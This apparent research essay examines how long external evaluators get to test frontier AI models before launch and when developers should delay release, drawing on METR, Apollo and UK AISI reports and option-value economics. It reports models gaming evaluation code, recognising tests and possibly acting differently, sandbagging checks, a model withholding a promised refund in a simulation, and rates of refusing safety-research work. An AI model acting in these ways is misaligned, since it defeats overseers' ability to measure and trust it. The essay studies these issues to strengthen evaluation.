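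METR's standard method is to mark these attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted them as successes, the horizon rose above 270 hours. When it discarded them, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

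Earlier OpenAI models had caused much less trouble, as the table shows. The GPT-5.4 figures come from an AI-generated news item, Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*. They are less reliable than the other figures, which METR published itself.

| Model | Time horizon if cheating counts as failure | Time horizon if cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 3 hours 50 minutes |
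| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 13 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | More than 270 hours |

Part of the jump for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the test itself, since METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. Still, a decision about how to treat cheating that once changed the result by less than half could now change it more than twentyfold. To settle the matter, METR would have had to close the loopholes or write new tasks before repeating the runs and the human review. A tester who schedules only one round assumes that the model won't find a loophole.

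METR had no reliable time horizon, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. This approach was reasonable under the circumstances, but it made the conclusion depend more on OpenAI's own figures than METR presumably intended.

Checks also take longer when a model recognises that it is being tested, because testers have to read the transcripts to find out what it was trying to do. In one of Apollo Research's tests of whether GPT-5.6 Sol would deliberately underperform, the model tried to work out what the testers wanted. In about 70% of the samples it was completely wrong about what they were measuring, according to the news site Forkast. Testers therefore can't correct the results by assuming that the model always makes itself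 look safer, or always weaker, than it is.

Reading transcripts may not be enough either. In testing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a tool that interprets the model's internal activity to look for signs that the model recognised a contrived blackmail scenario as a test. Anthropic found these signs very often, including in transcripts where the model wrote nothing about being tested. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to being tested, the model almost stopped mentioning the test, but the unspoken signs remained fairly common.

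To find out whether a model's recognition that it was being tested affected a result, a tester has to repeat the test with a more realistic scenario, or with the internal signals of that recognition suppressed, and compare the outcomes. This at least doubles the number of runs. A tester without access to the model's internals can only use the more realistic scenario, which someone has to write.

### Starting earlier, and what it costs

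Testers can save time near the launch by working on earlier checkpoints. This works best for finding faults in the test, because a broken task is broken for every version of the model. Before it had the final version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used an earlier checkpoint to do the slow work of reviewing many of the model's failed runs by hand. It found that some tasks were broken or ambiguous. When METR left out seven of them, the final model's time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

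Results about the model itself go out of date faster. METR (2026) recorded its observations about an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November. In those 47 days it also finished its deeper assessment inside Anthropic, and it referred readers to that assessment for a fuller picture. Testers who use a checkpoint should leave enough time to repeat a small but important part of the test on the final version. If the results differ much, they need to repeat the rest too, and they lose most of the time they gained by starting early.

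Earlier checkpoints can also provide evidence unavailable from the final version. Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts of its dangerous-capability tests from the final Opus 4.6, two partly trained snapshots of it, and a version trained only to be helpful. Another Claude model graded the transcripts for signs of deliberate underperformance, and a researcher read the ones it flagged. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary that quotes the system card, reports that staff also checked cases where scores fell sharply from earlier to later checkpoints. A model that suddenly gets worse at a dangerous task may have lost the ability or started to hide it, and a tester who sees only the final version wouldn't notice the change.

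Much of the preparation can happen before there is a model to test. Testers can write tasks, time human experts on them, train graders and agree on how to treat cheating. A team planning a laboratory trial can get ethical approval and recruit participants. Doing this early could remove months of waiting before the trial, though the laboratory work would still take eight weeks.

Tests prepared in advance may turn out to be too easy. Anthropic uses rule-out tests, which show that a model lacks a dangerous ability if it fails them, and rule-in tests, which show that it has the ability if it passes. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, which give a quick answer as long as the model is weak. Once a model passes one, Anthropic can no longer use that test to rule out the ability and needs other evidence, which may take weeks to collect. It is therefore worth preparing a harder test in case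 the model passes the easy one.

Even a new set of tests can become outdated quickly. METR doubled the number of long tasks in its January revision, and 99 days later it added the warning about measurements above 16 hours.

Before training, developers and testers have to rely on forecasts. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated how far OpenAI's models might advance in the next six months. It simulated many plausible growth rates based on past models and took a value near the top of the range, which gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that even this would be too low to pose either danger it was considering, AI that greatly accelerates AI research or AI that can sustain itself independently of people.

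If Smith's figures are right, the forecast held: GPT-5.4, whose result METR added to its list on 10 April, reached 5.7 hours, or 13 hours with cheating. But as METR acknowledges, a forecast based on past progress can't anticipate a breakthrough or an unusually large training run. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurances about the model and its training without verifying them. A forecast like this can help a developer decide how much security to have in place before training and which tests to prepare, but it's a poor substitute for testing the model once it exists.

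Outsiders have trouble making such forecasts from training compute because they lack the data. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 62 models and found that only seven had both a public estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. None of the closed models from 2026 in the sample had a compute estimate. Developers know how much compute they used, so they can forecast their own models better than anyone else can.

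Finally, testers can run a few benchmarks and predict the scores on the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They found that two numbers for each model account for most of the differences between models, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on many others. Their method used scores on five well-chosen benchmarks to predict the known scores, with a median error of 3.93 points.

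That figure is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the five benchmarks using the same data and counted the scores they already had as errors of zero. A more realistic test used 27 newly released models and only the data available before each one came out. With five scores for each new model, the median error was 4.83 points. With errors of that size, a developer that has decided to add safeguards once a model scores 50% can't tell from a prediction of 46% whether to add them.

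The public scores also come mostly from tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and the use of software tools, so they are better suited to predicting another mathematics score than to predicting whether a model will cheat on a task or help someone make a weapon. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that running a benchmark can also show where a model fails and whether it has seen the test data before. A developer short of time could reasonably predict the routine scores and give transcript reviewers the days it saves.

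## Comparing the time needed with the time testers get

METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and thorough red-teaming takes more than three weeks. External testers rarely get that long before a launch. In most cases where the length of access is public, they had about a week.

The norm in the EU's Code of Practice is at least 20 business days. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for external evaluations, uses the same number but, as miclchen quotes it, describes that much time only as "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems". Under AEF-1, a week might therefore be enough for a minor update to a model the testers already know.

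The table converts the published testing times into business days, counting the first and last days. The conversion is approximate where a source gives only a number of days or weeks.

| Model and launch | Tester | Published figure | Business days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | miclchen |
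| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | 5 | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 17 | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week | 5 at most | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 9 | METR |
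| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | One week | 5 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days | 6 | miclchen |
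| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | No access before launch | 0 | ITPro |

Some of these figures give the time a tester had access, and others give the time it spent working. The two figures for o3 would agree if OpenAI had counted working days.

Only three of the 13 entries are longer than six business days, all of them METR's tests of OpenAI models. The GPT-5 test comes closest to the norm. METR got its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the launch on 7 August, and had preliminary results after 17. It isn't clear from the public record whether METR kept its access until launch day.

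Automated benchmarks would fit into almost any of these windows. A time-horizon evaluation fits into five to ten business days if the tasks are ready and nothing breaks. Only the GPT-5 window allowed more than three weeks of red-teaming, and none was long enough for a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, whose sessions alone took eight weeks.

Four of these cases have dates precise enough to show how long the developer had to act on the results. METR finished testing o1-preview on a Monday, and OpenAI launched the model that Thursday, with two business days in between. There were three business days between METR's preliminary results on GPT-5 and the model's launch, and two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5, which left one business day before launch.

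The testers may have passed on warnings earlier. METR also judged that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little risk of the kinds it studied, so OpenAI had nothing to fix. If METR had found a serious problem, two or three days would hardly have been enough to retrain the model.

### Less testing than the calendar suggests

In practice, METR had less than the full two weeks to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. According to its published log, METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second checkpoint was the final one. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

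METR collected all the results in its report after the warning about the bug, except where it says it is describing an early checkpoint. That left it two days to produce results for the preliminary report and a week until it published the final one. METR did use some of the earlier days to find broken tasks, but a reader who sees "two weeks" would probably imagine two weeks of testing the model that OpenAI released.

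METR also had to wait for information that its conclusions partly depended on. On 5 November it sent OpenAI a list of questions, including whether training had given the model a reason to hide its reasoning. It received answers to the most important ones on 10 November.

Even when testers have the right model, they may not be able to use it fully. In July 2026, testers told Axios that they often share a single rate-limited access point with other testers, so they quickly reach their usage caps and can't run large evaluations before launch.

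Suppose a tester needs 400 long agent runs, about as many as METR did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and each run uses 5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. At a limit of 2 million tokens a minute, the full 2 billion tokens take about 17 hours. If five testers share the limit equally, each needs three and a half days. A bug like the one METR encountered would add another three and a half days, which is longer than the UK institute's whole test of Opus 4.6.

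Tokens may be a better measure of some tests than days. According to Anthropic, CAISI used tens of millions of tokens in its week with Opus 4.6. METR had allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million for one attempt at one task, although using more than 5 million rarely helped much. The two organisations were testing different things, so CAISI didn't necessarily do too little. But a developer that reports only how long testing lasted leaves out most of what readers need to judge the test.

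### What testers can do in a few days

Charnock and colleagues describe external access by how deeply evaluators can examine the model, how much the developer tells them about it, and how long they get. Their categories for time are no access before release, less than a week, one to three weeks, and more than 20 business days. Most entries in the table are at the short end of this scale.

The comparison assumes that the number of testers stays the same, so that more weeks mean more hours of expert work. A developer can partly make up for a short window by adding testers. Microsoft assigned more than 70 experts to red-team GPT-5 over several weeks, according to the system card passages that miclchen collected. However, Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so it is not an independent tester.

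Longer windows require the developer to provide staff to supervise the testers and may delay the release. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest matching the level of access to the model being tested. For a minor update, querying the model from outside, with little background information, might be enough. They think full access to a model's internals is appropriate when its abilities have made a large jump or when its release depends on the evaluation.

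This is sensible, but the developer has to decide whether an update is minor before testers have tested it. METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a "low-risk incremental improvement" only after measuring it, and relied partly on OpenAI's assurances. If a developer gives testers three days because it expects no surprises, the testers are also less likely to find any.

The UK institute used its three days with Opus 4.6 to study one question, whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if a developer used it internally. It found no sabotage in its set of tasks. The model refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with about 60% for two earlier Claude models.

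Three days were evidently enough for the institute to give a useful answer to a narrow question. The institute acknowledged that it had tried a limited number of scenarios, looked at no other route to harm, and could have missed extremely rare sabotage. It had also tested an early snapshot, although it later confirmed that its findings appeared to hold for the final model.

A short test can also reveal something serious. In its week with the same model, CAISI ran hundreds of hacking challenges and had the model help security experts with real tasks. In the process, CAISI discovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities in open and closed software, which it planned to report to the maintainers. It's much easier to show in a week that a model can find such flaws than that it can't.

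Apollo Research ran some preliminary tests on Opus 4.6 but gave no formal assessment. It found no egregious misalignment, but the model's output often included statements that it was being tested, so Apollo believed it would learn little more without new experiments. In a summary it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, Apollo said that its testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

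The UK institute had a similar problem. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of its interactions with the institute, compared with about 11% for the two earlier models. But when asked which of two conversations was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, more often than either earlier model. The institute published its findings with a warning that the model might behave differently in real use, while Apollo gave no assessment.

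Both choices are defensible. The institute could at least report what the model did in its scenarios, while Apollo's choice meant that nobody could mistake a limited test for proof that the model was safe. If Apollo had reported only that it found no egregious misalignment, many readers would have been reassured even though the model had recognised the test.

More time would have helped Apollo only if it could have built tests that the model didn't recognise. Twenty business days from the second checkpoint would have ended on 20 February 2026, 15 days after launch. Apollo didn't say whether 20 days would have been enough.

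### Whether the windows are shrinking

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4 but only days for some later models. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests. That reply is fair for benchmarks but less convincing for expert red-teaming.

Outside testers may have had a long time with GPT-4, but the public record doesn't confirm it. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, but didn't state how long each of them had access. For GPT-4o, red-teaming began in early March 2024, roughly two and a half months before the launch on 13 May.

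After that, the testing periods don't shrink steadily. METR's tests of OpenAI models lasted about 5 business days for o1-preview and GPT-4.5, at least 11 for o3, 17 for GPT-5 and 9 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK institute's tests of Claude models lasted at most 5 business days, then 6, then 3, and it had no access to Mythos 5.1 before launch. That looks more like a decline, but four releases are too few to establish a trend, and the last reflects a decision to exclude the institute rather than a shorter schedule.

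Some of the variation may be reasonable. GPT-5 was a major release, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was an incremental one three months later. If developers release small updates more often, the average window can shrink even if testers get as much time as before with each major model. With only 13 entries, it is hard to tell whether this is happening.

In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios doesn't say how many testers or which models this concerned, so their accounts are difficult to compare with the table. Testers also have an interest in asking for more time, as developers do in describing a fast test as efficient.

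Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that the short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all seem to result from testers depending on the companies' goodwill. This is plausible, since a tester that demands four weeks can lose its invitation. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* makes a similar complaint about the companies, which alone decide what to release and when, though it doesn't claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous.

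Testers have disclosed short testing windows even though they depend on developers' goodwill. METR described its three weeks with o3 as "only three weeks", and Anthropic published Apollo's refusal in its own system card. OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that relied on confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions in response to OpenAI's review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

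A bigger difficulty is that the table includes only windows that someone chose to disclose. miclchen points out that many models had external tests with no published duration. A developer may prefer to publish a long window because it looks responsible, while a tester may mention a short one to explain why its conclusions are weak. The typical undisclosed window could therefore be longer or shorter than a week.

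The time outside testers get also doesn't reliably show how long the developer tested the model. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran about fifty rounds of an automated audit. In each round, twenty AI agents looked for misbehaviour, and a model used their findings to suggest where the next twenty should look. One finding was that Opus 4.6 reliably refused ordinary requests to synthesise controlled drugs but occasionally complied when the request used molecular formulas. An outside team with three days could not easily have matched this audit.

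But Anthropic was short of time too. It left out 3 of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, a public benchmark, partly because of timing, and its system card has a section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure". The missing challenges hardly mattered, since the model solved almost all the others.

The compilation by miclchen ends in April 2026, and testing arrangements have changed since then. METR now does some of its work inside Anthropic, and Apollo has placed staff inside OpenAI. When a tester is present throughout development, the number of days between first access and launch matters much less than what the tester can see and whom it can tell.

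### Results after launch, or never

Outsiders can judge a test only if someone publishes the result. SemiAnalysis, a California technology research firm, looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found model-specific results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models. These figures come from China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report.

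The companies may have tested many of these models privately. The count also gives every release the same weight. Nine companies can't have produced 857 major models, so many of the releases were presumably small or minor versions. A company that published results for its main model but not for ten smaller versions would have a disclosure rate of 9%. Counting only each company's most capable models would be more informative.

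Even so, the figures are bad news for anyone who relies on published results to decide whether to use a Chinese model. Of the 31 models with results, 22 got them only after launch. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and people have already copied these models by the time results appear.

Sometimes an outside tester supplies results that the developer hasn't published. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the model's abilities as an agent matched those of models like Claude Opus 4.8. Z.AI published no results on agent security, which includes whether an attacker can take over an agent by hiding instructions in an email or document. CAISI tested this, presumably after the weights were public. None of the publicly available attacks it tried succeeded, and GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more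 red-teaming than the other open-weight models CAISI had evaluated, though less than closed American models.

This reassuring result is useful to a company deciding whether to let GLM-5.2 read its email, but a bad result would have come too late for the copies already in use.

Reports on Western models have also come out after launch. METR's *Evaluation reports* dates its report on GPT-4o to 7 August 2024, 86 days after launch, and its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 4 April 2025, more than a month after launch. Red-teaming of GPT-4o continued until late June, well after people had started using the model. OpenAI released the model's new voice features later, so the last tests may still have informed the decision to release them.

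A developer can learn a test's result before the report is published. METR gave OpenAI preliminary findings on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before launch and published its report on launch day, as it had for o1-preview, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5. OpenAI got these results just early enough to consider them, but customers, journalists and governments without their own access got them too late to influence the launch.

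System cards can be late or missing too. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, the equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Both companies may still have run their tests, but outsiders had no way to check.

Anthropic published a long system card when it released Opus 4.6, but not its full argument that the model was unlikely to commit sabotage. It published that argument in a report on 10 February 2026, five days after launch. It may well have finished the underlying work before deciding to release the model.

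The report claimed that Anthropic's alignment assessment, which drew partly on external testing, had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. The external alignment testing in the system card consisted mainly of the UK institute's three days and Apollo's inconclusive work. A third tester, Andon Labs, noticed some misconduct while measuring how well the model could run a simulated vending-machine business. For example, the model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. Most of the evidence for the claim therefore had to come from Anthropic, and outsiders needed time to examine it. METR (2026) completed its review of the report in March, when Opus 4.6 had been on sale for at least three weeks.

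## Deciding whether to wait for the result

If a test won't finish before the planned launch, the developer can launch anyway or postpone. Postponing has obvious drawbacks, because customers go without the model and the developer earns nothing from it. The benefit is easier to overlook because the test may well find nothing wrong.

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model to run more safety tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), the launch was a week away, and OpenAI didn't know how long the tests would take. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*). OpenAI published the weights on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

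### Why irreversibility makes waiting valuable

Economists first made Altman's argument about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how much people will value it in future. An owner who preserves the area can still build on it after learning that development would be worth more, but an owner who builds first can't restore the wilderness if it turns out to have been worth more. Anyone who ignores what they might learn will therefore undervalue preservation. Henry (1974) developed the same idea in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

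The OECD uses the term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. This value exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more. Developers can easily forget the last condition. If a developer postpones a launch by a month and nobody tests the model during that month, the decision to launch is no better informed.

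Arrow and Fisher didn't assume that the owner dislikes risk. Waiting can be the better choice even for someone who cares only about the average outcome.

The argument for holding back is simplest when the choice is all or nothing. It has exceptions when people choose how much to develop. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, it can fail if people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later. A developer either publishes a model's weights or doesn't, so the simple version applies.

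Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, used similar reasoning to argue that a firm should commit to an irreversible project only when the cost of delaying it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

### A rule for waiting

To make this comparison for a safety check, a developer needs five estimates:

- *q*, the chance that the model has a serious flaw
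- *d*, the chance that the test finds the flaw if there is one
- *H*, the harm avoided by finding the flaw before release instead of afterwards
- *c*, the cost of each month of delay
- *t*, the number of months until the result arrives

The test finds a serious flaw with probability *q* × *d*, and each such discovery avoids harm *H*. The developer should therefore wait if:

*q × d × H > c × t*

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights, but a safety test needs another month. There is a 5% chance that the model has a serious flaw, and the test has an 80% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. Finding it before publication would avoid $1 billion in harm, and a month's delay would cost $10 million. The expected benefit of waiting is 0.05 × 0.8 × $1 billion = $40 million, which is more than the cost of the delay, so the developer should wait.

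Comparing the full outcomes also favors waiting. Suppose the model is worth 100 to society if nothing goes wrong. Publishing today carries an expected harm of 50, which leaves 50. Waiting a month loses 10 of that value but reduces the expected harm to 10, which leaves 80. A developer that asks only whether the benefits of publishing today exceed the risks will publish today, even though waiting is better.

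Now suppose the developer keeps the model on its own servers and continues the test after launch. If the test finds the flaw, the developer withdraws the model, which prevents 90% of the harm. Finding the flaw before launch would prevent only the remaining 10%, so *H* falls to 100. The benefit of waiting is then 4, which is less than the 10 lost by waiting, so the developer should release the model. Whether 90% is realistic depends on the flaw. For example, withdrawing the model doesn't recover files that have already been stolen.

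The table shows how far each estimate in the open-weight example can change before waiting stops being worthwhile, if the others stay the same.

| Estimate | Value in the example | Release is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious flaw | 5% | Below 1.25% |
| Chance that the test finds it | 80% | Below 20% |
| Harm avoided | 1,000 | Below 250 |
| Monthly cost of delay | 10 | Above 40 |
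| Months of delay | 1 | Above 4 |
| Share of the harm that withdrawal prevents | 0% | Above 75% |

The developer doesn't need precise estimates here, because any one of them can be wrong by a factor of almost four without changing the decision. But the errors multiply, so if the developer has overestimated *q*, *d* and *H* by a factor of two each, the true benefit of waiting is only 5.

There is also a limit to how long any test is worth waiting for. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that, for an all-or-nothing choice, the value of keeping the option open can't exceed the value of the information. In the example, even a perfect test would avoid an expected harm of only 50, so the developer shouldn't wait more than five months for it.

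### What the rule leaves out

The rule considers the test as a whole, but most tests find the easy problems first. Suppose the test has a 50% chance of finding the flaw within two weeks, 80% within a month and 85% within two months. Waiting the full two months satisfies the rule, with a benefit of 42.5 and a cost of 20. But the second month adds only 2.5 to the benefit and costs 10. The developer should apply the rule to each additional week or month and stop waiting when the next one would cost more than it adds to the benefit.

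Fixing a flaw that the test finds also takes time. If the fix takes two more months, the delay adds a loss of 20 in the 4% of cases where the test finds the flaw, or 0.8 on average. False alarms cause delays too. Both effects are minor in this example, but a test that often flags sound models could cause more loss than it prevents.

The harm is the hardest number to estimate, and a single figure doesn't show how bad the worst cases could be. If one serious flaw in a hundred were 100 times as harmful as the rest, the average harm would roughly double, and so would the benefit of waiting. For a harm that society couldn't recover from, an average may be the wrong basis for the decision.

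The rule also doesn't distinguish the developer's losses from other people's. The developer bears much of the cost of delay, while other people suffer most of the harm. Suppose lawsuits and lost customers would cost the developer a tenth of the harm in the open-weight example. Waiting would then bring the developer a benefit of 4 at a cost of 10, so it has a financial reason to publish immediately even though waiting would be better for society.

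### Gradual adoption while people learn

Economists have studied this conflict between private and social interests in more detail. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how quickly an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI while people are still learning whether it is dangerous.

In one model, each industry uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome called a disaster. If a disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the new technology can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become. People learn about the danger just by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen.

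An industry should switch to the new technology once:

*yearly gain from switching > yearly chance of a disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × long-run loss if stuck*

This condition resembles the rule for waiting. The left side is the loss from another year of delay, and the right side is the expected harm that the delay avoids. As the disaster becomes less likely, more industries meet the condition, starting with those where the damage would be smallest. Adoption is therefore gradual and typically speeds up later.

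In an example from Acemoglu and Lensman, a new technology has a 20% chance of ever causing a disaster, and if it does, the disaster comes after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology can't switch back, and the damage is one to five times an industry's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

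A technology that brings faster growth should spread more slowly only if the damage from a disaster would exceed the technology's benefits. Faster growth makes the technology more capable and a disaster correspondingly worse. It also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay matters less. When the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

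In the model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they ignore some of the harm to others. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use at different rates in different industries, or keeping it out of the most dangerous ones until the risk has fallen.

The figures of 40 and 60 years are a poor guide to how long a developer should delay a particular model, because people in this economy learn very slowly. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of one has fallen only from 20% to about 8%. In the earlier example, a clean result from a one-month test lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 5% to about 1%. Without a test, it would take about 32 years of waiting to reduce the odds of disaster by the same factor, so a good test is worth far more than delay alone.

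### Mandatory testing and liability

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles model a developer that can give its algorithm to a small group of users, measure the harm to society, and then release the algorithm to everyone or withdraw it. They have published two versions of the model, with different conclusions about what a regulator should do.

The original version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer that chooses how novel to make its algorithm. In the model, a more novel algorithm is more useful, but its harm is harder to predict. Testing the algorithm on a tiny group reveals the harm completely.

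One study found that regulatory approval of each release isn't enough, because developers still build algorithms that are too risky. Making developers pay for all the harm they cause would solve the problem, but a company can't pay more than it has. With payments capped at the developer's revenue, liability alone no longer worked. Combining capped liability with mandatory testing came close to the best outcome, and its only drawback was that it delayed algorithms safe enough to release immediately.

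*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, May 2026 version) assumes that developers are more optimistic about the harm than the rest of society, and that the regulator can't tell how optimistic each one is. Under these assumptions, liability fails even without a cap, because an optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases too early. A tax on the expected harm also fails, because the regulator would have to know what the developer believes to set it correctly, and developers could pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

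The best policy in this version has two stages. First, the regulator either allows a full release or requires a limited test, depending on how uncertain the harm is. After a test, it either approves the release or orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm.

The new result only partly replaces the old one. In the 2026 version the algorithm already exists, so the model leaves out the possibility that developers would respond to an approval rule by building riskier algorithms. A regulator worried about both problems might want liability as well as approval. Both versions assume that the regulator judges the harm correctly and acts in the public interest, though Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to measure and that dominant firms may influence the rules.

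The 2026 version's treatment of irreversible releases also doesn't fit open weights well. In that version, the regulator has to allow or forbid such a release at the start, based on the expected benefits and harm, because a test couldn't inform any later decision. But a developer can test an open-weight model privately before publishing it. The decision becomes irreversible only on publication, so Arrow and Fisher's reason for waiting still applies.

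### The case for releasing now

Some flaws appear only when many people use a model. In an interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, Altman says that the only way to address AI's risks appropriately is to "ship product and learn". This challenges an assumption behind the case for waiting, which is that information arrives whether or not anyone goes ahead. Arrow and Fisher make this assumption, as do Acemoglu and Lensman. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call it "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*.

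In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that the harm shows up only in use, and is more likely to show up the more people use the technology. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 15% chance that it also does harm of 10 in each. Releasing it to everyone has an expected value of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 in the first period. By the end of that period the regulator knows whether the technology is harmful and can withdraw it if it is. If the second period counts for 90% as much as the first, it adds 0.9 × 0.85 × 1 = 0.765. The total is 0.265, so it is worth accepting an expected loss in the first period to learn whether the technology is harmful.

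Learning about flaws through use is a good reason to release some hosted models, but only if they can be withdrawn. In Gans's model, when adoption is irreversible, a regulator who expects the technology to be beneficial should adopt it more slowly than if there were nothing to learn. A pessimistic regulator may still allow some use, purely for the information. So even if only use can reveal a model's flaws, it doesn't follow that a developer should immediately publish the weights, which can't be recalled. It could first run the model on its own servers for a limited group.

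The case of schools illustrates why the disagreement is hard to settle. Gans points out that a laboratory test may detect that AI makes assessment harder and discourages students, but miss new ways of learning that develop over years. Acemoglu and Lensman worry that schools may be unable to stop using language models even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. Both could be right, in which case neither testing the models beforehand nor withdrawing them afterwards would work well.

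Flaws that appear only in use reduce *d* in the rule for waiting. In the open-weight example, a test that can detect only a tenth of serious flaws isn't worth a month's delay, but the developer should look for a better test before deciding that waiting is pointless.

Delay also keeps a model from people who could use it for defence. Claude Opus 4.6 found unknown software vulnerabilities in US government tests, and each month without a model that can do this leaves such flaws open for longer, which counts against waiting. A developer can reduce this harm by giving defenders access first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations used its Claude Mythos model to secure their software. But organisations outside the programme, such as small hospitals, still have to wait. If open models remain about three months behind closed ones, a longer delay may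 also leave defenders without the model when attackers already have a similar one.

A rival may release its model anyway, so a developer may lose customers by waiting without making anyone safer. AI companies disagree about when to slow down. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming model Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that days before another OpenAI announcement, Anthropic, by contrast, had insisted its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down.

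A rival's release reduces the benefit of waiting if the danger is an ability that the rival's model also has, such as finding ways into computer networks, because attackers can use that model instead. In the open-weight example, a 50% chance that this makes the delay useless would cut the benefit from 40 to 20, which still exceeds the 10 lost by waiting. If the flaw is specific to the developer's model, such as a tendency to deceive its users, waiting keeps its full benefit because the rival's release doesn't cause the same harm.

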